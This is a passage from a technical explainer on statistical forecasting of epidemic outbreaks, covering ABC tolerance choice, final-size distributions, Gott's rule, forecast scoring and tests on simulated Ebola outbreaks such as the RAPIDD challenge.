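| E | 13, 12, 19 | 0 | 4% | 13% |
| F | 8, 8, 17 | 33% | 19% | 20% |

The band keeps B and rejects C, although they are about equally probable under the Poisson model. C has six cases too many in one interval and is otherwise close, but the band penalises that excess twice because it carries over into the next total. Under the negative binomial model, three reports barely distinguish the runs. Even E, which is heading for 80 cases, has 13% of the weight.

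The choice between the Poisson and negative binomial models matters more as counts grow. For an expected count of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 32 under the Poisson model and about 450 under a negative binomial with a size of 5. A difference of 10% can therefore be enough to reject a good run under the Poisson model, but it has little effect under the negative binomial.

*Efficient data augmentation for fitting stochastic epidemic models to prevalence data* (2016) tried binomial and negative binomial reporting on an outbreak at a British boarding school. With binomial reporting, the particle filter degenerated severely, which suggested that the model was wrong in some important way. Negative binomial reporting generally gave similar median estimates but considerably wider intervals.

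Extra variation in the counts may belong in the transmission model, so wider intervals do not always describe the uncertainty better. *Consistent and fast inference in compartmental models of epidemics* (2022) notes that modellers can put this variation in transmission, in reporting, or in both. In *Noise Is Not Error*, Romero-Severson, Ribeiro and Castro (2018) simulated 100 epidemics with the same growth rate and no reporting errors. When they fitted a smooth growth curve to the early part of each one, the estimated rates differed widely, entirely because of chance in who infected whom. A branching process with a small k already includes that kind of chance, so a forecaster who sets the reporting noise from the scatter of the counts may include it twice.

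### Why forecasters widen a tolerance

A forecaster may allow a larger mismatch because the reports are noisy, because the transmission model cannot reproduce the counts, or because too few simulations would otherwise be accepted. Worden and colleagues widened their tolerance partly because the count rose quickly in late September and early October 2018. Their model, in which R tends to decline steadily, could not easily produce both that rise and the slower growth before it. They also wanted a steady supply of accepted simulations. Report quality affected only their lower limit of 15 cases below the reported count, which they kept tight because they expected the authorities to remove few published cases.

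A forecaster might allow a wide tolerance because the reports are noisy, because too few runs would otherwise survive, or because the model can't follow the counts. Only the first reason is about the data. A faster computer could fix the shortage of runs and a better model could follow the counts more closely, but neither would change the reports. A tolerance based on noisy reports should therefore shrink only when the reports improve, or when someone finds out that they were better than expected.

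Modellers often have more than one reason for the mismatch they allow. *Ecological drivers of African swine fever virus persistence in wild boar populations* allowed average errors of two infected carcasses, one infected hunted animal and 5 km of spread per month. The modellers considered this accurate enough for planning control measures, and stricter limits would have taken too much computing. How much error is acceptable for planning depends on what the users of a forecast need, which again is not a property of the reports.

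The extra width in the forecast reflects genuine uncertainty if the reports are noisy. But if the forecaster allows more mismatch only to get enough accepted simulations, the extra width is an approximation error that pulls the results towards the prior. Wilkinson calls allowing mismatch for this reason a pragmatic compromise and says most people use ABC this way.

A wrong model is worse, because more computing cannot fix it. For example, a very simple model might have the same number of people, m, fall ill in every interval, so that the totals are m, 2m and 3m. The best match to counts of 10, 18 and 30 is an m of 9.6, which gives 9.6, 19.2 and 28.8. Two of these totals are off by 1.2, so no run can pass a tolerance of 1. A model with randomness can get closer by chance, but that luck will not continue when the forecaster extends the accepted runs into the future.

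Frazier, Robert and Rousseau (2017), in *Model Misspecification in ABC*, studied this problem in general. They proved that, under certain conditions, ABC with a wrong model settles on the parameters that bring its summary statistics closest to the data, but its intervals need not have the right coverage. They also ran an experiment in which the model assumed a variance of 1 while the data had a variance of 1, 2 or 3. For each variance they made 1,000 data sets of 100 numbers, and for each data set they kept the closest 1% of 25,000 simulations. They then checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true mean:

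| True variance | Plain keep-or-discard rule | With regression adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (model correct) | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | 96% | 72% |
| 3 | 91% | 46% |

Regression adjustment, a popular refinement, shifts the parameters of each accepted simulation to where they would probably be if its counts matched the observed counts exactly. This gave shorter intervals, which helped when the model was correct. When the model was wrong, the intervals were just as short and, in the worst case, missed the true value more than half the time.

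### Tightening the tolerance in stages

Many modellers use ABC-SMC, which starts with a wide tolerance and tightens it in stages called generations. In each later generation, they draw parameters from the previous generation's survivors, change them slightly, and weight them to correct for no longer drawing from the prior. Unlike a particle filter, which moves from one report to the next, ABC-SMC usually compares whole simulated outbreaks with all the data in every generation.

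Theng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A real-time forecasting framework for emerging infectious diseases affecting animal populations*, applied it to the 2007 outbreak of horse influenza in Australia, counting each property with infected horses as one case. For the Sydney area, they planned eight generations that would reduce the tolerance from an average of 50 cases a day to six. They chose these values in pilot runs and stopped any analysis after two days, including time in the computing queue. If an analysis was stopped, the forecast came from the last generation with enough survivors, so the final tolerance could depend on how busy the computers were. The tolerance limited the sum of the daily errors, so a run could be accepted even if most of its error fell on one day.

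The modeller can also use the simulations to set the tolerance. *Epydemix*, a software package for epidemic models (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025), offers two ways to do this. One is to run a fixed number of simulations and keep the best few per cent. The other is ABC-SMC with no tolerance limit in the first generation. Each later generation's tolerance is the median distance among the runs kept in the previous one. Keeping the best half of the six example runs gives A, B and F, the same result as a tolerance of ±3. But this rule would keep half of the runs even if all of them were hundreds of cases off.

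Silk, Filippi and Stumpf (2012) showed in *Optimizing Threshold–Schedules for Approximate Bayesian Computation Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* that a fixed percentage can also produce a posterior very different from the true one, because the survivors may gather around parameters that fit fairly well and never reach those that fit best. In *Adaptive Approximate Bayesian Computation Tolerance Selection*, Simola, Cisewski-Kehe and colleagues (2019) adjust the percentage according to how much the last generation changed the results. They find the parameter value whose estimated probability density grew by the largest factor, c, and set the next tolerance so that a share 1/c of the current survivors would pass. If the density there doubled, half would pass. If it grew by only 5%, about 95% would pass, and further tightening would change the results little. They also use c to decide when to stop.

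### Checking the fit

A simple check is to tighten the tolerance after the run. *Estimating a novel stochastic model for within-field disease dynamics* (2019), a study of a banana virus, removed the worst-fitting accepted simulations step by step and found that the estimates hardly changed. *On the use of approximate Bayesian computation Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) develops this into a method that gives results for a range of tolerances from a single run with a wide tolerance. For a forecast, it makes sense to check the projected counts and their range as well as R, since the upper end of the range can change a lot while the median stays the same, as in the six-run example.

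Stable results don't prove that the model is right. Frazier and colleagues suggest plotting the share of surviving runs against the tolerance. With a correct model and plenty of data, halving the tolerance should leave about half the survivors if there is one unknown parameter, and about a quarter if there are two. With a wrong model, the share falls towards zero while the tolerance is still above zero. Early outbreak counts contain too little information for the forecaster to rely on this rule directly, but the forecaster can treat some simulated outbreaks as if they were real and see how the curve looks when the model is certainly correct.

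*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) describes another common check, which is to simulate new data from the accepted parameters. If the resulting intervals miss much of the real data, either the model is wrong or the fitting has failed. With a one-step filter, the check must use new runs, because the runs that passed the filter match the counts by construction. With a small k, most new runs will die out early, so it is fairer to compare only those that reach a certain size.

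The forecaster can also look at the direction of the errors. If the allowed mismatch is ±6 cases and every simulation that passes is five or six cases below the latest count, the model is falling behind the epidemic.

Such checks could have caught some of the errors in Theng and colleagues' forecasts, but not the largest ones. Six of their 12 forecasts were too high. In three of the six, the epidemic had already peaked but the model fitted the peak poorly, which was visible when they made the forecast. The other three, made before the peak, were much further off. The counts did not yet show the full effect of the control measures, so a close fit to them could not have prevented the error.

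## From matched simulations to projections, and why they widen with time

The forecaster turns a matched simulation into a projection by running it past the last report, under the same rules, until nobody infects anyone else. The runs diverge over time because each has different parameters and a different number of active cases, meaning patients who have yet to infect others. A forecast describes the spread of the runs on a given date or after they have all ended.

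### Medians, percentiles and smoothed curves

For a four-week forecast, the forecaster sorts the runs by their totals four weeks ahead. The median is the middle total, and the 95% prediction interval extends from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

Worden and colleagues kept 320 to 330 runs, so only about eight lie beyond each end of the interval. A second set of 320 runs could easily have five or eleven beyond the same point, so the ends of the interval are much less stable than the median. Kelly and colleagues kept 21,036 runs, so more than 500 lie beyond each end.

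Each interval applies to a single date. If a chart joins the intervals for many dates into a band, more than 5% of the runs will usually fall outside it on at least one date, because different runs are extreme on different dates.

A few hundred runs also leave gaps. If no run ends at exactly 1,012 cases, simple counting gives that total a probability of zero, even though it is possible. Worden and colleagues filled the gaps with kernel density estimation, which replaces each run with a bell curve around its total and averages the curves. To choose the width of the curves, they left out one run at a time and checked how well the others predicted it. Because the largest final sizes are far apart, they used log-normal curves for final sizes, which are skewed and get wider as the total grows.

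The filter's tolerance can put the lower end of the interval below the number of cases already reported. With 875 cases reported by 25 February 2019, Worden and colleagues projected a median final size of 990, with a 95% interval from 860 to 1,295. The lower end is 15 cases below the reported count, which is also the furthest below it that they allowed a simulation to be. A forecaster could avoid this by adding each run's future cases to the reported count, but that assumes the reported count is right.

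Forecasters usually give the median because the distribution of final sizes has a long upper tail. In Kelly and colleagues' projection without vaccination, the median was 213 cases, but a few very large runs pulled the mean up to 360. The 95% interval was 65 to 1,450. The mean can also depend on computing limits. Worden and colleagues stopped any run that passed 300,000 cases, which lowers the mean but does not change the median. Anyone budgeting for many outbreaks still needs the mean, because the rare large ones account for much of the total cost.

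### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because of chance in who infects whom, because the parameters are uncertain, because nobody knows exactly how many people are infected now, or because behaviour or control measures change later. These errors grow at different rates.

An error in R compounds. If the serial interval is 14.5 days, new cases change by a factor of about R^(t/14.5) in t days. An R of 1.3 instead of 1.1 therefore produces (1.3/1.1)^(14/14.5), or about 1.2, times as many new cases after two weeks, and about 1.9 times as many after eight. A few weeks of reports are often not enough to distinguish these two values of R.

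An error in the number of active cases, by itself, makes the forecast wrong by the same factor at every horizon. If there are 30 active cases and the forecaster thinks there are 20, the forecast of new cases is always too low by a factor of 1.5. In practice this error often occurs together with an error in R, because a forecaster who misses the most recent infections will also underestimate R.

Chance works differently again. For n active cases, the standard deviation of new cases g generations later, divided by their mean, is

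√[σ² (1 − R^(−g)) / (n R (R − 1))], where σ² = R + R²/k

This ratio grows at first but levels off when R is above 1, because chance matters less once there are many cases. The table compares the three kinds of error. The columns for chance use an R of 1.2 and a k of 0.5.

| Horizon | R is 1.3, not 1.1 | 30 active cases, not 20 | Chance, 20 active cases | Chance, 2,000 active cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
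| 2 weeks | × 1.2 | × 1.5 | ± 37% | ± 4% |
| 4 weeks | × 1.4 | × 1.5 | ± 50% | ± 5% |
| 8 weeks | × 1.9 | × 1.5 | ± 66% | ± 7% |
| 26 weeks | × 8.1 | × 1.5 | ± 87% | ± 9% |

In a small outbreak, chance can therefore be the main problem for the first month or two, but in a large one it hardly matters compared with a small error in R.

Some forecasting methods vary only the parameters and leave out chance. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty*, measured how much uncertainty this omits. They forecast the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong from its 60th day, keeping transmission constant at a level where the outbreak would shrink. Including chance made the uncertainty 1.3 times as large. They also simulated an epidemic with two waves, known parameters and no superspreading beyond Poisson variation. The second wave was smaller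 on average than the first but had a higher variance, because its size depended on how many people the first wave had happened to infect.

Future changes are the hardest to project because the counts so far contain no information about a treatment centre that opens next month or an attack that closes one. A simulation includes such changes only as far as the modeller has assumed them. Worden and colleagues assumed that R would decline at rates similar to those in earlier Ebola outbreaks, so their intervals cover only the uncertainty within that range.

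### Final size when R stays below 1

If R stays below 1, the final size has a simple formula. Let T be the number of cases that one active case leads to, including itself. That patient infects R people on average, and each of them leads to another T cases on average, so

E[T] = 1 + R × E[T], which gives E[T] = 1 / (1 − R)

The variance has two parts. One comes from the differences among the R chains that the patient starts, and the other from chance in how many chains there are:

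Var[T] = R × Var[T] + σ² × E[T]², which gives Var[T] = σ² / (1 − R)³

For several active cases, the means add up and so do the variances. These are the results for 20 active cases and a k of 0.5:

| R | Mean number of cases, including the 20 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 224 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 664 |

Patients who have already finished infecting others must be added to these totals. Raising R from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the expected number of cases and triples the standard deviation, but that difference in R is too small to measure reliably in most outbreaks.

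The standard deviation is not enough to construct an interval. For an R of 0.8, two standard deviations on either side of the mean would run from minus 44 to 244 cases. The exact probability of ending with j cases, starting from n active ones, is

P(T = j) = (n/j) × P(j patients infect j − n people in total)

*Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) derives the version for a single first case. If an outbreak starts with n cases and ends at j, those j patients together infected j − n people. The factor n/j removes the sequences in which the outbreak would have ended sooner. For n = 20 active cases, an R of 0.8 and a k of 0.5, the formula gives a median of 78 cases and a 95% interval from 30 to about 295.

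Epidemiologists also use the distribution to estimate R and k from the sizes of outbreaks that have ended. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, did this for monkeypox in the DRC between 1980 and 1984. They estimated an R of 0.30 and a k of 0.36 from outbreak sizes, and the same R and a k of 0.33 from detailed records of who infected whom. But the 95% interval for k was much wider with sizes alone (0.14 to 2.57) than with the detailed records (0.17 to 0.75).

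Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, used the mean and variance to ask how precise a forecast could be if R were known exactly. For an outbreak from one case with a k of 1, the standard deviation of the total exceeds the mean once R is above about 0.41. The limit on precision is much looser for an outbreak already under way, because chance differences in how many people each case infects partly average out when there are more active cases. With 20 active cases and a k of 0.5, the standard deviation doesn't exceed the mean until R is about 0.88.

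### Final size when R is above 1

If R stays above 1, an outbreak can end only by chance. *Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages* (2012) shows that an outbreak with one active case, a k of 1 and a constant R above 1 has a probability of 1 − 1/R of never stopping. With 20 active cases and a k of 0.5, the chance that all their chains die out is about 28% for an R of 1.1 and only 0.5% for an R of 1.5. If any chain survives, the simulated outbreak grows without limit, so there is no average final size.

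Real outbreaks end because R falls, so the final size depends on when it falls. The quenching model makes this easy to see. Start one case with an R of 2 and a serial interval of 14.5 days, and let R decline by either 1% or 0.5% a day:

| | R declines by 1% a day | R declines by 0.5% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Day on which R reaches 1 | 69 | 139 |
| Average new cases in the second generation, about day 29 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
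| Average total by the fourth generation, about day 58 | 18 | 24 |
| Average final size | 49 | 364 |

After a month, the two outbreaks are nearly the same on average, and with only a handful of cases, chance varies the counts too much for any filter to distinguish them. Yet their final sizes differ by a factor of seven, so a projection made at that point depends almost entirely on the range of speeds the forecaster assumed.

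Even if forecasters knew when control measures would begin, chance would still make an outbreak's final size hard to predict. Drake also studied outbreaks in which R was 2 or about 1.1 until control measures began and 0.5 afterwards. In both cases, the standard deviation of the final size was larger than the mean for every delay he tried, and the ratio grew with the delay. Getz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Tactics and Strategies for Managing Ebola Outbreaks and the Salience of Immunization*, ran an Ebola model 20 times with the same parameters. Four outbreaks died out early, and the other 16 had between 128 and 3,627 cases. The lengths of those 16 varied much less, from 177 to 240 days, but this is largely because the model reduced transmission on a fixed schedule, so it doesn't show that the end of a real outbreak is easy to predict.

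### Gott's rule

Gott's rule avoids assumptions about R. The forecaster assumes only that the current count, Y₀, is a random share of the final size. If that share, α, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, then the final size is Y₀/α, and

P(final size > y) = P(α < Y₀/y) = Y₀/y, for y of at least Y₀

Setting this probability to one half gives a median of 2Y₀. For the 95% interval, α runs from 0.025 to 0.975, so the final size is between Y₀/0.975 and 40Y₀. With 48 cases, Kelly and colleagues got a median of 96 and an interval from 49 to 1,920. The mean is infinite because the probability of very large outbreaks falls too slowly as size increases.

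Worden and colleagues applied the rule to 875 cases and published a 95% interval of 921 to 17,498. This is actually a 90% interval, because its limits correspond to shares of 0.95 and 0.05. The correct 95% interval is 897 to 35,000.

The main objection is that forecasters don't observe an outbreak at a random point in its course. They start work soon after the first reports, when the share is likely to be small if the outbreak is hard to control. Worden and colleagues point out that the rule would then give too low a number, and that it would give too high a number for an outbreak that health workers can stop quickly.

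Choosing a random day would not help either, because most days in a growing outbreak come before most of the cases. If the total doubles every two weeks for 20 weeks and then stops, the final size is 32 times the count on the middle day, while the rule's median is only twice that count. On almost half of all days, the final size is above the upper end of the rule's 95% interval. Real outbreaks slow down before they stop, so the error is usually smaller.

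The rule also ignores everything except the count. When no one has fallen ill for a month, it still gives a 50% chance that the outbreak will double. Worden and colleagues used it as a minimal baseline for their other methods, but it came closer than any of them in the end.

### Why turning points are hard to predict

Some forecasters fit a smooth curve to the counts instead of simulating individual cases. A common choice is the logistic curve, which rises exponentially, slows down and levels off at a final size K:

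total on day t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here r is the early growth rate and m is the day on which the total reaches half of K. If r is 0.1 per day, a curve with a K of 1,000 and a midpoint on day 60 has a total of 47 on day 30, while a curve with a K of 10,000 and a midpoint on day 83 has a total of 50. The totals are close because the early curve depends almost entirely on r and on the product K × e^(−rm), so a later midpoint can offset a larger final size. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, show that predicting a logistic curve is ill-conditioned, so small errors in the data or the model can cause very large errors in the forecast.

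Control measures raise a similar problem. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, modelled a lockdown in which people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. R eventually settles at R0 × p/(p + q). Growth slows as people enter confinement, whether R settles above or below 1, so a slowdown doesn't show that the epidemic will peak. With an R0 of 10, the epidemic shrinks if 9% of people end up outside confinement and keeps growing if 11% do.

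Castro and colleagues fitted the model to COVID-19 counts from Spain up to 29 March 2020. It matched those counts well, but the 95% interval for its projections ranged from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth. Only 26% of the fitted versions had a peak caused by the lockdown. The epidemic did peak around 18 April, but that doesn't prove the 26% figure wrong, because Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, after the data ended. Even with data up to 9 May, the date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

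Even when Castro and colleagues used artificial counts without any errors, a wide range of futures still fitted the growing phase, and adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range. This limits what the curve alone can reveal, but other information can help. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that projections of the final size stabilised only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. The season gave some indication of when that point was, since mosquitoes become scarce from May and the turning point probably came before then. When the modellers fixed the turning point close to its true date, the projections approached the final estimate.

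### Calculating the distribution without simulation

For a branching process, it is possible to calculate the probabilities directly. The tool is a probability generating function, a polynomial or series that stores the probability of each number as the coefficient of a power of s. For the die that generated outbreaks A and B, it is

G(s) = 4/6 + s³/6 + s⁶/6

The term s³/6, for example, represents the 1/6 chance of infecting three people. Multiplying two such functions gives the function for the total number of people infected. The function for the nine newest patients in outbreak B is therefore G(s)⁹, and its coefficients are the probabilities of each possible number of new cases. The first coefficient, (4/6)⁹, is the 2.6% chance of no new cases. Replacing s with G(s) moves the calculation one generation ahead.

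The final size from one case has its own function, H, which satisfies

H(s) = s × G(H(s))

The factor s counts the first case, and G(H(s)) adds the final sizes of the chains that this case starts. For the die, the coefficient of s⁴ is 0.049, so an outbreak has a 4.9% chance of ending at exactly four cases, as outbreak A did.

When the model has several kinds of patients, such as age groups, H usually has no convenient formula. A computer can instead solve the equation at many points on a circle in the complex plane and recover the coefficients by averaging, a method called a Cauchy integral. But the equation can have more than one solution, and the wrong one would give meaningless probabilities. Okada and Nishiura (2026), in *Computing total progeny distributions of multi-type Galton–Watson processes*, proved that for points inside the unit circle, only the right solution has size 1 or less.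 A computer can find it by starting from zero and applying the equation repeatedly. On a circle of radius r, the error after m rounds is at most r^m, so for r = 0.9, 132 rounds bring the error below one in a million. The method also works for R above 1, but the probabilities then add up to the chance that the outbreak dies out, instead of to 1.

Forecasters also need probabilities for a series of reports. Boudreau and St-Onge (2026), in *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series*, give each week's reports their own variable in a generating function and include the chance that a case goes unreported. With many weeks, the full calculation would have too many terms, so they use the function to calculate the means and covariances of the reports, then fit a log-normal distribution to those. Estimating R this way from four weeks of simulated data took about 0.3 seconds, compared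 with 3.5 minutes for ABC-SMC with 1,000 particles and eight generations.

In 1,000 simulated epidemics, the method's prediction intervals contained the later counts about as often as they should. For influenza hospital admissions in US states in late 2024, the intervals were generally too narrow, and in some states the forecasts missed the start of the epidemic. The calculation was accurate in the simulations, so the likely cause is that the model left out things such as changes in behaviour and season, which faster computation would not fix. The log-normal approximation also works poorly for low counts, which makes the method less suitable for the first weeks of an Ebola outbreak.

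### Scoring a forecast

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 5% scores −3.0 and a probability of 1% scores −4.6. It is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe. A forecast that gave the actual outcome a probability of zero scores minus infinity, however good the forecaster's other predictions were, which is one reason to smooth the simulated totals.

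Coverage is the share of prediction intervals that contained the value later observed. For 95% intervals it should be close to 95%, but checking this takes many forecasts. Ten correct and independent 95% intervals all contain the true value about 60% of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence. *EpiFlow* (2026) calculates coverage across locations on the same date. Unexpected changes often affect neighbouring places together, so 50 locations may provide far fewer than 50 independent tests. Coverage also doesn't penalise wide intervals, so a forecaster could get 100% by always predicting between zero and a billion cases.

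The interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain for epidemiologists, does penalise width. For an interval that should contain the value with probability 1 − α, it is

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the observed value

The distance is zero if the value is inside. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so every case outside the interval costs as much as 40 cases of extra width. The weighted interval score, or WIS, combines the median m with K intervals:

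WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ] / (K + ½)

Here y is the observed value, and lower scores are better. The score is in units of cases and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. *EpiFlow* describes the score as the de facto standard for epidemic forecasts.

Here are two forecasts of next month's new cases, with their scores for two possible outcomes:

| | Wide forecast | Narrow forecast |
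|---|---|---|
| Median | 40 | 45 |
| 50% interval | 30–55 | 40–50 |
| 95% interval | 10–120 | 35–60 |
| WIS if there are 48 cases | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| WIS if there are 70 cases | 15.6 | 18.3 |

The narrow forecast is better if the case count is close to what the forecaster expected. If the count is 70, the narrow forecast is worse, even though its median is closer, because 70 is ten cases outside its 95% interval.

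The log score and the WIS can rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31 to one with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If 190 cases occur, the first has a slightly better log score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider distribution gave 190 a higher probability. The second has a better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because its predictions were closer. A hospital that prepared enough beds for the 95th percentile would also have done better with the second forecast, with 128 beds instead of 118, although both numbers are far too low.

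Bracher and colleagues recommend looking at each horizon separately, because long-range errors are often so large that they dominate an average, especially for cumulative counts, in which errors build up. The log score also gets worse at longer horizons even when the forecast probabilities are correct. If 20 different case counts are equally likely next week and 200 are equally likely in two months, a forecast with the correct probabilities scores −3.0 for next week and −5.3 for the later date.

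## Tests on simulated epidemics whose true course is known

After a real outbreak, a forecaster can compare a forecast with later reports, but nobody learns the true R or number of infections. In a simulated outbreak, the modeller sets R and has a record of every infection. To test a method, the modeller simulates an epidemic, drops or distorts some of the cases to imitate reporting, fits the method to the resulting data and compares the results with the true values.

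Because the true course of a simulated epidemic is known, a modeller can find out where a forecast error comes from. Fitting the same model to complete and distorted counts shows how much the distortion worsens the forecast. If the model that produced the data still forecasts poorly, the cause must be the reports, chance or the fitting, because the model itself is right. A modeller can also easily simulate hundreds of epidemics to check how often the forecast intervals contain the true values.

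### Smooth curves and cumulative counts

King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2014), in *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested a method that many modellers used during the West African Ebola epidemic. They simulated 1,500 epidemics of 39 weeks, 500 at each of three levels of reporting noise. Each epidemic had an R0 of 1.4, ten initial infections and a population the size of Guinea's, and on average one case in five was reported. They fitted a deterministic model to each epidemic twice, once to the weekly new cases and once to the cumulative counts. Such a model leaves out chance, so the same parameters always produce the same curve.

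The estimates of R0 were about right on average in both versions, but with cumulative counts, the 99% intervals contained the true R0 only about 25% of the time. The model left out chance but otherwise had the right structure, and King and colleagues gave it the true incubation and infectious periods, so the intervals missed that often because of how the method handled the errors.

To see why, suppose each week's report has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 cases. The error in the cumulative count then has a standard deviation of 30 after nine weeks and about 32 after ten, and the correlation between the two errors is 0.95. The cumulative curve drifts away from the truth so smoothly that a slightly wrong growth rate fits it very well. Because the fit is so close, a method that assumes independent errors underestimates the noise and gives an interval that is much too narrow.

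The deterministic model also makes forecasts too certain. It leaves out chance, so the uncertainty grows too slowly as the forecast extends further ahead. King and colleagues recommend stochastic models fitted to counts of new cases, and say modellers should never fit to cumulative counts.

### Does the criticism apply to the one-step filter?

The one-step filter also compares cumulative counts, but its simulations are random, which solves only part of the problem. King and colleagues also fitted both random and deterministic models to real Ebola counts from 2014, and for Liberia the random model gave intervals no wider than the deterministic one. Both models gave an R0 of 1.9 (95% interval 1.7 to 2.2) when fitted to weekly cases and 2.0 (1.9 to 2.1) when fitted to cumulative counts.

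If the reports are exact and the tolerance is zero, it makes no difference whether runs are compared with cumulative totals or weekly new cases, because a run that matches every total also matches every week's new cases. When the reports contain errors, an early discrepancy carries over into every later total, so a filter that requires a close match on many dates may keep runs that are too similar to one another. Worden and colleagues used only a few dates and a high upper limit, so this effect was probably weaker in their projections. King and colleagues didn't test this kind of filter, so the 25% figure doesn't apply to it, but the projections' intervals may still be too narrow for the same reason.

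Taylor, Dushoff and Weitz (2016), in *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R0 of Ebola*, found a safer way to use cumulative counts. They simulate thousands of random outbreaks for each candidate R0 and estimate each outbreak's growth rate by fitting a simple curve to its cumulative count. They estimate the real outbreak's growth rate the same way, and their interval for R0 includes each candidate for which the real growth rate is in the middle 95% of the simulated ones. The curve may fit poorly, but the interval doesn't depend on a close fit because the real and simulated counts are treated the same way.

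Their simulations also show how much uncertainty comes from chance alone. They ran 10,000 Ebola outbreaks from a single case with the same parameters and followed the 58% that reached 50 cases for another 42 days. In theory, cases should have multiplied by e (about 2.7) every 21 days, but the measured time for this growth ranged from 17 to 30 days in the middle 95% of outbreaks. For a single outbreak where it took 20 days, the method gives an R0 of 2.10 with an interval from 1.80 to 2.45. One of the first published estimates for Guinea in 2014 was 1.51, with an interval from 1.50 to 1.52. The interval from the simulations is about 30 times as wide, even though this example had no reporting errors. A forecaster with noisy reports would have to add the same kind of noise to the simulated counts, which would widen the interval further.

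### The RAPIDD Ebola forecasting challenge

King and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both tested methods on data from models much like the ones they fitted. The RAPIDD challenge, which a programme of the US National Institutes of Health ran from September to December 2015, was closer to real forecasting. *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers simulated four Ebola outbreaks in Liberia with a model of individual people and households that included treatment units, safe burials and changes in behaviour. Sixteen academic groups and government agencies formed eight teams. The teams knew that the outbreaks would include control measures, but not which ones, how strong they would be or when they would occur.

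The teams' data got worse with each scenario, from a detailed patient list with little noise in scenario 1 to sparse, noisy counts in scenarios 3 and 4. Scenario 4 was also the only one in which the control measures failed to stop the outbreak. At five points in each outbreak, the teams forecast new cases for each of the next four weeks, as well as the peak and the final size.

These are the average percentage errors of the weekly forecasts. The combined forecast is a Bayesian average that gave more weight to teams whose earlier forecasts had been more accurate. The simple benchmark extrapolates from recent counts without modeling transmission.

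| Scenario | Eight teams: median (range) | Combined forecast | Simple benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: good data | 24% (10–64%) | 9% | 31% |
| 2: intermediate data | 48% (27–84%) | 40% | 37% |
| 3: poor data | 63% (36–156%) | 46% | 124% |
| 4: poor data, uncontrolled | 24% (15–60%) | 13% | 35% |
| All four | 40% (30–83%) | 27% | 57% |

In scenarios 2 and 3 the best single team beat the combined forecast, but over all four scenarios the combined forecast was better than any team. The organisers calculated it only after the challenge. A plain average of the teams' forecasts had an error of 30%, the same as the best team's, though it needs no weights and no advance knowledge of which team will do best.

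A later test, *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, varied the combination of models with R because different models did well at different stages of an outbreak. This adaptive combination beat the usual kinds, but only in simulated outbreaks in which nobody was immune at the start.

The organisers also had the model that produced the outbreaks refitted by people who did not know what noise the data contained. Its weekly forecasts were still wrong by 24% on average. The teams' median error was 40%, so noisy data, chance and the difficulty of fitting may account for more than half of that error. This estimate is rough, because the people who refitted the model knew its geography but did not use the situation reports that the teams received.

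More complicated models were not more accurate. Two of the three most accurate models had only two parameters, but so did the least accurate, a logistic curve. The two best teams fitted their models to recent weeks, whereas the logistic curve had to fit the whole outbreak from the first report.

The teams were overconfident on average. Their 50% intervals contained the true number of cases 39% of the time, and individual teams ranged from 0% to 82.5%. Two teams gave intervals whose width was only about a tenth of their central estimates.

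At the first time point, forecasts of the final size had errors of 260% to 800%. By the second, just before the peak, they were within about 20% of the true value, although every model was too optimistic about scenario 4. Over the whole challenge, about half of the intervals for the final size contained the true value, and a third lay entirely above it.

Scenario 4 shows why a model should not be judged by its short-term forecasts. The weekly errors were as low as in scenario 1, but the median error in the timing of the peak was eight weeks, compared with zero in the other three scenarios. At the fourth time point, noise made the reported cases fall for a while although the true number was still rising. Most models treated the fall as a decline in transmission. Even the model that had produced the data failed to predict the renewed rise, so a better model of Ebola would not have been enough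 to prevent this error.

### Estimating the latest R

*Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2018) describes a challenge entry that used particle MCMC and a drifting transmission rate. The forecasts assumed that this rate would stay constant after the last report. In the counties of scenario 1, the 50% intervals contained between 50% and 60% of the later counts at short horizons and over 70% at ten weeks, by which point they were too wide. The forecasts were also too high at long horizons, where fewer than 40% of the counts were above the median. This was probably because R was falling in the simulated outbreak, which the forecasts did not allow for.

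Their central estimates were among the least accurate in the challenge, but Viboud and colleagues rated the intervals around them among the two best calibrated. How good the forecast was depends on whether the user needs a single number or a range that reflects the actual uncertainty.

The constant rate was also hard to estimate, so the forecast started from a rate that was partly a guess. Funk and colleagues assumed an incubation period of six days and a reporting delay of a week, which meant the latest counts contained almost no information about transmission in the last 13 days.

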